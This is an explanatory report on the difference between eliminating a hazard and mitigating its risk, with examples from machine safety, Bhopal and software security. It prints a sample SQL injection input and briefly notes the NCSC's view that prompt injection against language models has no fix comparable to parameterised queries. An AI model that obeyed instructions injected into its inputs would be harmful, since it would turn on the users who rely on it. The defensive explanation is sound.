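# Mitigation versus solution in safety engineering: what counts as having fixed a class of failure

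## What do engineers mean by removing a hazard, and what by reducing its risk?

Safety engineers try to keep machines, plants, vehicles and software from harming people. They can remove a hazard by changing the system so that the danger is no longer there, or reduce its risk by leaving the danger in place and making the harm rarer or milder. For example, a factory that uses a poisonous glue could remove the hazard by giving up the glue, or reduce the risk by installing fans. Engineers in many industries prefer removal where possible, and they have written that preference into their standards. They agree much less on when either approach counts as fixing a problem. The disagreement turns up in software security, aviation and medicine, and lately in arguments about AI models that people can manipulate through their inputs.

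### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

A workshop cleans metal parts in an open tub of flammable solvent. The hazard is the flammable vapour above the tub. The harm is the burn a worker would suffer if the vapour caught fire. The risk combines how likely that burn is with how bad it would be. If the owner installs an extraction fan and swaps the ordinary light switch for a spark-free one, the risk that remains is the residual risk. The hazard also remains, because the tub still gives off vapour.

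These meanings follow ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machines, whose 2010 text the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) adopts unchanged. In that standard, harm means only physical injury or damage to health. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, is broader. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury, illness, lost equipment or a damaged environment.

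A short formula shows what a designer can do about a hazard. If an accident can happen in several ways, the expected harm per year is the sum

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … = Σ pᵢsᵢ

where each p is the yearly probability of one kind of accident and each s is its severity in some common unit, say lost working days. Take invented figures for the workshop. A flash fire at the tub has a probability of 0.02 a year and costs 10 days; a fire that takes the whole room has a probability of 0.0005 and costs 2,000 days. The sum is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 days a year, most of it from the rare event. A fan that cuts both probabilities to a tenth brings the figure down to 0.12. A smaller tub, which holds too little solvent to do more than 400 days' damage in the room fire, brings it to 0.4 without changing any probability. Giving up flammable solvent deletes both terms. ISO 12100 lists the same three levers: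 eliminate the hazard, lower the probability of harm, lower its severity.

Removing the solvent also requires the owner to know less than relying on a very good fan does. The figure of 0.12 depends on an estimate of how well the fan works. If the filter clogs and the fan only halves the probabilities, expected harm is 0.6 days a year, five times what the owner believed. With no flammable solvent in the building, the two terms are zero even if the owner has misjudged the fan. The replacement cleaner may add new terms.

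Engineers seldom have probabilities this precise, so the Department of Defense also lets them sort hazards into verbal classes. The four severity classes run from Negligible to Catastrophic, which covers any accident that could cause death, permanent total disability, significant irreversible environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. The five probability levels run from Frequent to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix converts each pair into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A Catastrophic hazard is rated Medium even when it is Improbable, so making it rarer still cannot lower its risk level.

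The matrix has one more row below Improbable, called Eliminated, which the department added in the 2012 edition for hazards that are no longer present. No amount of doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard into that row.

### The ranked lists

If removing a hazard is better than reducing its risk, designers should try removal first, and several bodies have turned that advice into an ordered list. The Department of Defense has an "order of precedence" with five steps. The designer first looks for a design or material that eliminates the hazard. If none is feasible, the second step is to change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. The third is to add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that interrupts an accident sequence already under way. The fourth is to add warning devices. The fifth is to use signs, procedures, training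 and protective equipment, and the department tells its programmes to avoid relying on these alone where the possible accident is Catastrophic or Critical.

The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), combined the first two levels, so that "design selection" covered both removing a hazard and reducing its risk, but the two have been separate since 2012.

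For ordinary workplaces the usual list is the one in NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*. NIOSH is the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government research body. Its five levels are:

1. Elimination: the employer changes the process so that it no longer needs the toxic chemical, the heavy object or the sharp tool.
2. Substitution: a safer thing takes the place of the source of the hazard, as when a printer changes from solvent-based to plant-based inks.
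3. Engineering controls: barriers, ventilation or modified equipment keep the hazard away from workers.
4. Administrative controls: training, job rotation, rest breaks, slower production lines and restricted access cut the time or intensity of exposure.
5. Personal protective equipment: gloves, respirators, hard hats and the like, worn by the people exposed.

According to NIOSH, elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to a process that is already running, but the simplest and cheapest at the design stage.

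ISO 12100 sets out three steps for reducing risk. The first is inherently safe design, which means choosing features of the machine itself. The second is safeguarding with guards and protective devices, and the third is information for use, from warning lights to the instruction handbook. According to a note in the standard, hazards can be eliminated only at the first step, but not every measure at that step eliminates one. Widening the gap between two moving parts until a hand can pass through safely removes a crushing hazard. Limiting the speed of those parts is also an inherently safe design measure, but a moving part can still strike someone.

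The lists line up roughly as follows, with the solvent tub as the example.

| What the measure does | Department of Defense | NIOSH | ISO 12100 (Department of Standards Malaysia) | At the solvent tub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the hazard away | Eliminate through design selection | Elimination, some substitution | Step 1 | Make parts that need no degreasing |
| Shrinks the hazard | Design alteration | Some substitution | Step 1 | Use a smaller tub |
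| Adds hardware against it | Engineered features or devices | Engineering controls | Step 2 | Fan, self-closing lid |
| Alerts people | Warning devices | No separate level | Step 3 | Vapour alarm |
| Relies on people's conduct | Signs, procedures, training, protective equipment | Administrative controls, protective equipment | Step 3, and measures by the user | Ban on smoking, fire-resistant overalls |

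Hospital safety teams rank their corrective actions on similar lines.

### Two meanings of "mitigation"

"Mitigation" is an especially confusing term in this field. The Department of Defense defines a mitigation measure as any action required to eliminate a hazard or, where elimination is not possible, to reduce the risk. A programme office that reports a hazard as "mitigated" may therefore have designed it out of the aircraft, or may have left it there and put up a warning sign.

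Software engineers generally use "mitigation" more narrowly, to mean something that makes a flaw harder to exploit or limits the damage but leaves the flaw in the code. One example is shuffling a program's memory layout so that an attacker cannot predict where things are. Another is advice to switch off a vulnerable feature until the vendor publishes a corrected version. Software engineers call the correction a fix, not a mitigation. So when a safety engineer and a security engineer both report that they have mitigated a problem, the safety engineer may mean that it is gone and the security engineer that it is still there.

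ISO's committee for machine safety avoids the problem by using a neutral umbrella term. The 2010 standard uses "protective measure" for anything intended to reduce risk. The draft of its successor, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), uses "risk reduction measure", which explicitly includes eliminating hazards. The revision was still a draft in the summer of 2026, when a notice from the German standards institute, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), gave the public until 14 September to comment.

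From here on, mitigation has the narrower sense of a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm but leaves the hazard in place. Elimination means changing a system so that, under stated assumptions, a given hazard is no longer present.

### Inherently safer design, and the tank at Bhopal

The chemical industry has its own tradition of working from the top of the list down. Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, first set it out in full in a 1977 lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak", according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). He questioned the habit of keeping large stocks of flammable or toxic material on site.

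Kletz started from the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. The plant converted only 6 per cent of its hot hydrocarbon at each pass and recycled the other 94 per cent, so it held far more flammable liquid than the reaction consumed at any moment. Designers at the time normally added equipment to control a hazard of this sort. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz proposed changing the process instead. The designer can use less of the hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less hazardous form, or eliminate hazardous equipment or operations.

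Some of his examples are plain cases of elimination. One way to purify helium is to pass it over a bed of very cold carbon. If oxygen contaminates the helium, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel purifies helium less efficiently, but it does not burn, so this explosion cannot happen however much oxygen gets in.

Kletz also distinguished inherent safety from passive safety, using fire protection as an example. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on, and its valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive because it works without any action, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Replacing the flammable material with a non-flammable one is inherently safer because it removes the need for insulation. The distinction is useful well outside chemistry, since a safeguard that needs no operator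 can look permanent even when it depends on maintenance that nobody checks.

The idea became famous because of an accident ten years after Flixborough. On 2 and 3 December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, over the people living around it. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, estimate that at least 1,750 people died, and probably as many as 2,500. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) reports at least 3,000 deaths and permanent health effects for more than 100,000 people.

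Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, a substance that one stage of the plant's process made and a later stage used up. In Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009), Kletz argued that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, he estimated, a broken pipe could have let out only a few kilograms, compared with about a hundred tons from the storage tank. The release would have been more than ten thousand times smaller, and the reduction would not have depended on alarms, refrigeration or an alert night shift.

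Whether removing the tank counts as elimination or mitigation depends on how one names the hazard. It eliminates the hazard of a bulk release, but the plant still makes methyl isocyanate and a pipe can still break, so it only mitigates the hazard of people breathing the chemical. Kletz was careful to use the comparative "safer", and wrote that inherently safer designs are no recipe for absolute and complete safety.

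Kletz reports that many companies responded within a year by cutting or eliminating their stocks of hazardous intermediates. But the National Research Council records that Bayer CropScience was still storing methyl isocyanate in West Virginia in August 2009, when the company announced that it would reduce the quantity by 80 per cent.

Progress was also slow elsewhere, for commercial reasons. Kletz's example is Higee, a compact rotating distillation unit that holds much less liquid than a conventional column. It worked and could halve the cost of the distillation equipment. But that equipment is a small part of a plant's total cost, and project managers would not risk a late start-up for a small percentage saving.

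### Does the ranking deserve its authority?

The lists rest more on reasoning than on measurement. The Department of Defense ranks its measures "in order of decreasing effectiveness" but gives no figures. NIOSH prefers its top three levels because they control exposure without significant human interaction, but it gives no figures either. ISO 12100 cites experience that well-designed safeguards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. All of this is plausible, but an employer can't learn from it how much better a ventilation hood is than a training course.

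How strongly the complaint applies depends very much on the control's place on the list, and at the top it hardly applies. A solvent that is not in the building cannot catch fire there, and no trial is needed to establish that. Someone does need to check that the solvent has really gone, for instance that nobody keeps a can of it in a cupboard for stubborn grease.

The order in the middle of the list is an empirical generalisation, and it will have exceptions. A well-fitted respirator that a worker wears all day may protect better than a hood with a failing motor. The bodies that publish the lists seem to accept this, since they also call for evidence that the chosen measures work. The Department of Defense requires programmes to validate the effectiveness of every measure they select, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, and NIOSH asks employers to evaluate their controls regularly.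 The ranking is best read as an order in which to look for measures, and is poor evidence that a particular one works.

A more awkward objection is that a substitute can bring a hazard that the original did not have. The standard example is the refrigerator. Early machines ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks poisoned people in their homes. Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which do not burn and are barely toxic. By the standards of any hierarchy of hazard controls, this was exemplary work, because replacing the old refrigerants removed the danger of being poisoned by them.

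In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that the new gases last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and the freed chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Many of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases. Some refrigerants now returning to use, such as ammonia and propane, are toxic or flammable.

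ISO 12100 requires the designer to check, after each protective measure, whether it has introduced new hazards or increased other risks, and to add any new hazards to the list of those identified. NIOSH asks employers to compare the potential new risks of a substitute with the original risks. The Department of Defense warns that a measure that suits one discipline may create hazards in another.

Such checks would have caught a flammable substitute for a toxic refrigerant, but they could not have caught ozone depletion in 1930, because nobody knew of the mechanism. A narrow definition of harm can also lead designers to overlook a known hazard. ISO 12100 covers injury to people and expressly excludes damage to the environment, so a designer could follow it without asking where the gas goes after it leaks. The military definition includes environmental damage, so the designer would at least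 have to consider the question.

Elimination is still preferable despite this objection. Household poisoning by sulphur dioxide did end, and the later harm does not cancel that benefit. But the refrigerant example shows that any claim that a change "eliminated the hazard" should state which hazard was eliminated and which new hazards the designer checked for.

### The rival view: a hazard is dealt with when its risk is tolerable

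Many engineers and regulators would say that the goal should be to make the residual risk tolerable rather than to remove the hazard. Once the risk is tolerable, they would consider the hazard dealt with even though it is still there. The ISO draft defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context according to the current values of society, with the law as a minimum. According to a note in the draft, this is usually the point at which further feasible measures or spending would not significantly reduce the risk.

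British law has the best-known version. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts had defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may stop only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner of the solvent tub has cut the risk to 0.12 lost days a year, and the next step is a new washing line that costs as much as the whole workshop, so the owner could probably stop.

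Supporters can defend it on the grounds that nothing else is workable. The same ISO draft assumes that all products and systems include hazards and therefore carry some residual risk. A rule that required eliminating every hazard would ban kitchen knives and passenger aircraft, so aviation regulators instead set numerical targets for how rare a failure must be. Money spent on removing the last fraction of one risk also cannot be spent on reducing a larger one.

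The approach also makes someone accountable. Before a US military programme exposes people to a known hazard, an official with the proper authority must formally accept the risk. For Serious and High risks, a user representative must concur first. If field experience later shows that the risk is higher or lower than previously thought, someone must accept the revised risk.

Critics question the risk estimate on which the acceptance depends. Ayres and Rohatgi wrote that Bhopal had put several assumptions in doubt, including the belief that engineers can know enough in advance about a complex chemical process to design a totally safe system. If engineers cannot foresee every route to an accident, their sum of probability times severity is incomplete, and a risk that looks tolerable may not be. ISO 12100 also warns designers not to take an absence of accidents as a sign of low risk. Chlorofluorocarbons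 showed that the doubt applies to eliminating a hazard too. It is less severe there, because engineers have to be right only about whether the hazard is gone and what replaced it, rather than estimate every route from the hazard to harm.

The other criticism is about who accepts the risk. Under the military rule, the command responsible for the people exposed has a say. At Bhopal, most of the people exposed lived in a shanty town that had grown up beside the plant's fence, and they had no comparable say in the size of the tank.

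The two camps are partly answering different questions. Tolerable risk is the sensible basis for deciding whether to keep running the plant, but formally accepting a risk does not change whether the hazard is still there. The 2000 edition of the Department of Defense standard required programmes to keep tracking hazards and residual risk throughout the life of the system, even after someone had accepted them. ISO 12100 similarly cautions that a machine design that is acceptable now may no longer be justifiable once technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk. The owner of the solvent tub may therefore have to reconsider whether it is acceptable when cheaper washing lines come on the market, even if nothing in the workshop has changed.

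## When is a whole class of failure fixed, and not just one instance?

Suppose a spark from a faulty lamp lights the vapour over the solvent tub, and the owner replaces the lamp. This point fix stops one known way for the fire to start. Giving up flammable solvent would be a class fix, because it would prevent every solvent fire in the workshop, whatever makes the spark. A class of failure is a set of possible failures that share a mechanism, so that one change could in principle prevent them all. Any failure belongs to many classes, some narrow and some wide, so "fixed" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the class.

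### One bug at three levels

Internet Explorer, Microsoft's old web browser, is a well-documented example. Its JScript component ran the small programs embedded in web pages and had a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. To do this safely, the collector has to track every variable that still refers to a piece of memory, and in some situations it missed one. A malicious page could then cause the collector to free memory that was still in use, and use that error to take control of the browser.

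*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) describes what happened next. Stone worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software. In September 2019 attackers were exploiting a case in which the collector missed a list of values, the "arguments array", while a page was sorting data. Microsoft's first patch did not work at all. A second patch, in November, fixed this case and a closely related one, in which the collector missed the same array while converting data to text. In January 2020 the attackers returned with a new attack, which differed from the September one mainly in referring to the values by name instead of by their position in the array.

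The November patch can be judged against three classes:

1. The collector loses track of the arguments array during a sort or a conversion to text. The patch fixed this.
2. The collector loses track of any JScript variable. The patch left this open, as the January attack proved, and Microsoft had to patch yet another case in April.
3. Any program uses a piece of memory after freeing it, a mistake that programmers call use-after-free. The patch did almost nothing about this. Use-after-free flaws made up 17 of the 58 previously unknown flaws that defenders caught attackers using in 2021, according to Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*.

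If a Microsoft engineer had announced in November that the bug was fixed, that would have been true of the first class but not the second. Stone (2020) records that Ivan Fratric, a colleague at Project Zero, had already found several instances of the second class in January 2018, and that one group of attackers then got four chances to exploit it. JScript was obsolete, but Internet Explorer 11 still enabled it by default. Removing JScript would have eliminated the second class but left the third open in other software.

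### A catalogue of classes

Security engineers share a list of classes of flaw called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the list, which contains more than 900 kinds of software and hardware flaw. The entries describe the mistake rather than the damage it leads to, and MITRE sorts them into four levels, from broadest to narrowest, called pillar, class, base and variant.

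SQL injection shows how the levels work. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a website's search box, and the site passes it to the database, which runs it. SQL is the language of the commands. These four entries lie on one branch of the list, from widest to narrowest:

| Level | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Improper neutralization | Any failure to make data safe before another component uses it |
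| Class | Improper neutralization in data query logic | The same mistake in any kind of database query |
| Base | SQL injection | Queries written in SQL |
| Variant | SQL injection: Hibernate | SQL queries built with Hibernate, a programming tool |

A company that cleans up all its Hibernate queries has fixed the bottom row. Its other SQL queries may be as vulnerable as before.

The base level is the most useful for judging a fix. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes a base weakness as detailed enough for an engineer to infer how to detect and prevent it. A pillar such as "incorrect calculation" is too broad for anyone to write a repair. MITRE therefore asks organisations that publish vulnerability records to label each with a base or variant entry where they can.

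How broadly a class is defined also affects the statistics. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* explains why some entries fell in that year's ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses. One was improper privilege management, in which software gives a user or program more power than it should have. It had 219 vulnerability records of its own, but would have had 633 if MITRE had included those filed under narrower entries, as it did in earlier years. The larger number would probably have kept it in the top 25. A reader comparing the 2024 and 2025 lists could mistake this change in counting for progress by programmers in controlling the problem.

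### How often do patched flaws come back?

Project Zero uses "variant" differently from MITRE, to mean a new flaw closely related to one that is already public. It has looked for variants among zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Google's yearly reviews cover the zero-days detected in real attacks. Stone counted variants for 2020, and Stone (2022) for the first half of 2022. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives the figure for all of 2022.

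| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| 2022, whole year | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The reviews for 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025 give no comparable share.

Some of the variants appeared because a patch blocked the attackers' route without correcting the underlying mistake. For example, attackers exploited a flaw in win32k, a core component of Windows, in 2021 and reached it by another path in 2022. In other cases, a later change undid a good fix. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, in 2013 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were using it in 2022.

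A fix for one bug can differ only slightly from a wider fix, as happened in FreeType, a library that Chrome uses to draw text. FreeType copied the width and height of images in a font into smaller variables that could hold nothing above 65,535, so an image 65,537 pixels wide counted as 1 pixel wide. FreeType then set aside far too little memory, and the image data overwrote the memory next to it. The developers had patched a similar overflow in 2014 by rejecting oversized images, but they checked the dimensions after copying them into the smaller variables. After attackers exploited the flaw in 2020, the developers moved the same check to the original values. Stone points out that doing this in 2014 would have prevented both problems.

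Stone calls a patch "correct" if it rules out any exploitation of the vulnerability, and "comprehensive" if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, covering all the variants. A patch that is only correct fully fixes one instance, while a comprehensive patch comes close to fixing the whole class. Microsoft's first JScript patch of 2019 was neither correct nor comprehensive. Stone estimates that more comprehensive patching and better regression testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022.

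The figures are good evidence that attackers benefit from narrow patches, but much weaker evidence of how often such patches fail, because the share is of detected zero-days and not of all patches. Thousands of other point fixes may have held, or nobody may have tested them. The rise from 25 to 41 per cent also does not show that patching got worse. Google suggests that defenders may also have become better at spotting variants and that attackers may have turned to them more often, and thinks several causes are probably at work. In the 2021 review, Stone wondered whether defenders find familiar kinds of flaw because those are the ones they know how to detect.

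There is also no formal rule for what counts as a variant. One of the six from 2020 was a flaw in Apple's font software that resembled one Microsoft had fixed in 2015 in its own copy of the same code. The two versions had diverged more than 20 years before, and Stone concedes that it is not clear Apple could have been expected to pick up the fix. Without this case, the share for 2020 would be 5 of 24, or 21 per cent. A looser definition of a variant would raise the share. Of the 58 zero-days in the 2021 review, only two seemed novel to Stone.

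Vendors can also work on a whole class of flaws directly. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) describes MiraclePtr, a defence by Chrome's developers that makes use-after-free flaws harder to exploit. In 2023, for the first time since Google began tracking, none of the zero-days detected in Chrome was a use-after-free. Programmers may still be making the same mistakes, so MiraclePtr mitigates the class but does not yet fix it.

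### The dispute over root causes

To avoid narrow patches, Stone recommends root cause analysis, which means working out what mistake made the attack possible before deciding what to change. Without it, engineers can easily block only the attack they have seen. They also need it to look for the same mistake elsewhere and to check that the proposed patch fixes it. The Win32k and FreeType cases strongly support this advice, because in both someone attacked again through the part of the problem that the patch had left unfixed.

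Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators can always add earlier events to the chain of causes, so the event they label the root cause depends on where they stop. They may stop at an event that looks familiar, or where the information runs out. At Bhopal, water got into the tank, the refrigeration was off, and the company had chosen to store the chemical in bulk. Investigators who stopped at the water would recommend better isolation of the pipes, while those who went back to the storage decision would recommend getting rid of the tank, as Kletz did.

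Peerally and co-authors make a related criticism of health care in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017). Hospitals borrowed the method from industry, and they argue that its name encourages investigators to look for only one cause or a few. An investigation can then produce an overly neat account of one incident in one hospital, followed by weak measures that do little to prevent another.

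MITRE's own scheme partly supports each side. It includes "chains", in which one flaw leads to another. If a program miscalculates how much memory it needs and then writes past the end of what it allocated, MITRE calls the miscalculation the primary weakness, or root cause. The scheme also includes "composites", in which several flaws must be present at once. For example, an attack that tricks a program into following a planted link to the wrong file depends on a predictable file name, loose permissions and a gap in timing. A developer can stop the attack by removing any one of these, so choosing one to call the root cause would be a matter of taste or of which was easiest to repair.

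The critics are right that investigators choose where to stop, and in practice that choice also determines which class of failure they address. In the FreeType case, engineers could stop at the unchecked width of an image, or go on to ask why the library used a programming language that lets a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. The second question would lead to a wider class and a repair that takes far more work. Some stopping points are still better than others. Stopping at the shortened copies of the numbers left a usable attack in place, which a researcher could have shown on a test machine in 2014. Hospital investigators usually can't rerun an incident with one thing changed, so a badly chosen stopping point is much harder for them to expose.

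### Four tests for a claimed fix

The four questions below do not come from any standard. They are a yardstick for comparing the cases that follow, which range from software to vaccines:

1. Which class does the claim cover?
2. Is the failure impossible under stated assumptions, or only rarer or milder?
3. Does the protection last if upkeep stops?
4. Does it hold against someone looking for exceptions?

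At most filling stations, the diesel nozzle is wider than the filler neck of a modern petrol car, so a distracted driver cannot put diesel into a petrol tank.

The class covers only putting diesel into a petrol car. A petrol nozzle still fits easily into most diesel tanks, and that mistake can wreck a diesel engine. Within its class, the device does very well on the second test because a standard diesel nozzle can't fit into a standard petrol filler neck, which makes the device a forcing function. It also passes the third test, since the protection comes from the shape of two pieces of metal and nobody has to maintain an alarm or remember a rule. It fails the fourth because anyone who wants to put diesel into a petrol car can use a funnel. That hardly matters at a filling station, where the problem is absent-minded drivers, but it would matter a great deal for a lock, which has to stop deliberate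 attempts.

### A fix can exist without being in use

Some manufacturers have dealt with the opposite mistake, putting petrol in a diesel car, by fitting a flap that opens only for a wide nozzle. Drivers still make the mistake in cars without the flap. People often confuse whether a fix exists with whether everyone has adopted it.

The delay can be long even for an ordinary patch. In July 2022 a researcher reported a flaw in the software for a graphics chip used in many Android phones and designed by the British company Arm. Android's security team decided not to fix it because they considered it specific to certain devices, and referred it to Arm. According to Google's review, Arm released a corrected version in October, and in November Google found attackers exploiting the flaw on phones. Android did not include the fix until April 2023, six months after Arm had published it. Developers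 of Linux, on which Android is built, discussed an older flaw and wrote a patch for it in 2016, but nobody submitted the patch. They fixed the flaw only in 2021, after attackers had used it against Android.

A class of failure can persist after a fix for it exists. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found that SQL injection was still common in 2025 among the zero-days in web-facing business equipment, although programmers have long known how to prevent it. Such a count measures how widely developers have adopted a fix. Finding out whether the fix works where they have applied it requires examining the design. When no fix for the class exists, someone has to invent one, but when companies have yet to adopt an existing fix, they need money, deadlines or rules.

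## Why do some software flaws have a complete fix while others only get harder to exploit?

SQL injection and memory-safety errors are two of the oldest and most damaging classes of software flaw. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with a small change to how they write queries. They have spent decades adding defences that make memory-safety errors harder to exploit, but the complete fix is to write the software in a different programming language, which takes far more work.

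### How a parameterised query works

A public library's website lets visitors search for books by author. When someone types Woolf, the site's program pastes the name into a command and sends it to the database:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'`

The database treats whatever stands between the two apostrophes as the name to look for. If a visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe in the name ends the text too early, and the database returns an error because "Brien" makes no sense as part of a command. That is only an accident, but it shows that a visitor's typing can change the command itself. Someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` produces this:

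`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

The letter a always equals itself, so the condition is true of every book and the site lists the whole catalogue. This does no harm in a public library, but the same trick on a hospital's website could list every patient.

One remedy is to clean the input, for instance by marking each apostrophe so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. This is a mitigation because it works only if the programmer remembers to do it everywhere and the cleaning code and the database interpret every character the same way.

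A parameterised query avoids the problem by sending the command and the data separately. The program first sends the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives anything from the visitor. The command compares the author column with one value, and nothing that arrives later can change that. The program then supplies the visitor's text, which the database uses only as that value. The text `x' OR 'a'='a` is now just a name that no author has, and a search for O'Brien finds O'Brien's books.

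By the four tests, this is a very good fix. It covers every value that a program passes through such a gap. Injection through those values is impossible as long as the database and the software that connects to it work as documented. A cleverer attacker has no advantage, because the fix does not depend on recognising attacks. Existing queries need no upkeep, but each new query has to be written in the same way.

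The fix doesn't cover table or column names, because a gap can stand only for a value. If the library lets visitors choose which column to sort by and pastes their choice into the command, the flaw returns. Programmers usually prevent this by accepting only names from a fixed list.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that parameterised queries "properly mitigate" SQL injection. He uses "mitigate" broadly, to cover what this report counts as elimination. His main warning is that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a language model does not keep instructions and data apart.

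### Second in the ranking, but rare on websites

Programmers have known about SQL injection since the 1990s. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of break-ins and data leaks then led to better defaults, and that the flaw is now rarely seen in websites. Yet SQL injection came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE had announced no newer edition in its *News & Events* (2026) by late October 2026.

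The two claims measure different things. As MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains, the ranking comes from 39,080 CVE records, the numbered public entries for known vulnerabilities, published between June 2024 and June 2025. Each weakness gets a score:

score = F × S × 100

F is the number of records with that weakness, rescaled so that the rarest weakness gets 0 and the most common gets 1. S is the average severity of those records, rescaled in the same way. A weakness with an F of 0.5 and an S of 0.8 would score 40. The formula doesn't include how many people use the affected software or whether anyone has attacked it, so a flaw in a plug-in with fifty users adds as much to F as one in a product with fifty million.

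CVE records also leave out most of what David C is talking about. Alec Summers, who leads MITRE's work on CVE and CWE, says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that flaws in bespoke, unpublished software never get a CVE number. A company that finds SQL injection in its own website repairs it without one. So the ranking mostly covers products that other people install, rather than the websites the NCSC claim is about. David C gives no figure, so his claim is best read as an experienced practitioner's judgement.

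A third measure counts attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) applied the same formula to 182 records from that catalogue, and the order changed considerably:

| Weakness | Rank among all reports | Known-exploited records | Rank among exploited records |
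|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that others will view) | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 4 | Below the top ten |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Use-after-free | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 20 | 1 |

MITRE suggests several reasons for such differences. Scanning tools find some weaknesses easily, which raises the number of reports. Attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own code, and some attacks are hard for defenders to detect, so the list of exploited flaws is also incomplete. Still, CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a notice announcing the ranking, is misleading when it describes the ranked weaknesses as the most critical ones that adversaries exploit. Two of the top four, cross-site request forgery and missing authorization, had no known-exploited records.

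The number of CVE records for SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year, according to MITRE. This is weak evidence that programmers are making the mistake more often, because the total number of CVE records also grew and more of them are now labeled by type of weakness.

SQL injection still causes break-ins. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* includes a 2025 flaw in FortiWeb, a Fortinet product that businesses use to protect their websites from attack. The flaw let outsiders send it database commands without logging in.

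The fix is well known and takes little effort, so the class survives for reasons that have little to do with technology. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) covers an August 2026 review in which CISA found that 41.5 per cent of the entries in its catalogue belong to "stubborn weaknesses", which have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA also found that three of today's ten most common weaknesses were already "unforgivable" in 2007 by a standard MITRE proposed that year, meaning that they were well-documented mistakes and trivial to exploit.

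CISA blames organisational culture and wants software producers to eliminate common classes of flaw. Help Net Security objects that the agency has urged this for years without explaining why voluntary pledges have achieved so little. David C's history suggests part of the reason. Websites improved when their development tools began to produce safe queries by default, so programmers no longer had to know about the danger, but a manufacturer maintaining its own old code may never have adopted those tools. CISA also encourages customers to ask vendors which classes they have eliminated and to write security into contracts, which would at least give such a manufacturer a commercial reason to look for these flaws.

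### What goes wrong in memory

A running program keeps its data in numbered cells of memory. In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, programmers must make sure that the program uses only the cells it has set aside. A memory-safety error occurs when the program reads or writes any other cell. It may write past the end of its space, as FreeType did with image data, or keep using memory after freeing it, as Internet Explorer did.

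Such errors are dangerous because the memory they affect may control what the program does next. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards in a region of memory called the stack. If it then copies a message into a space on the stack that is too small, the message can overwrite that address, and whoever wrote the message can influence which code runs next. David C groups these buffer overflows with SQL injection because in both cases data ends up acting as instructions.

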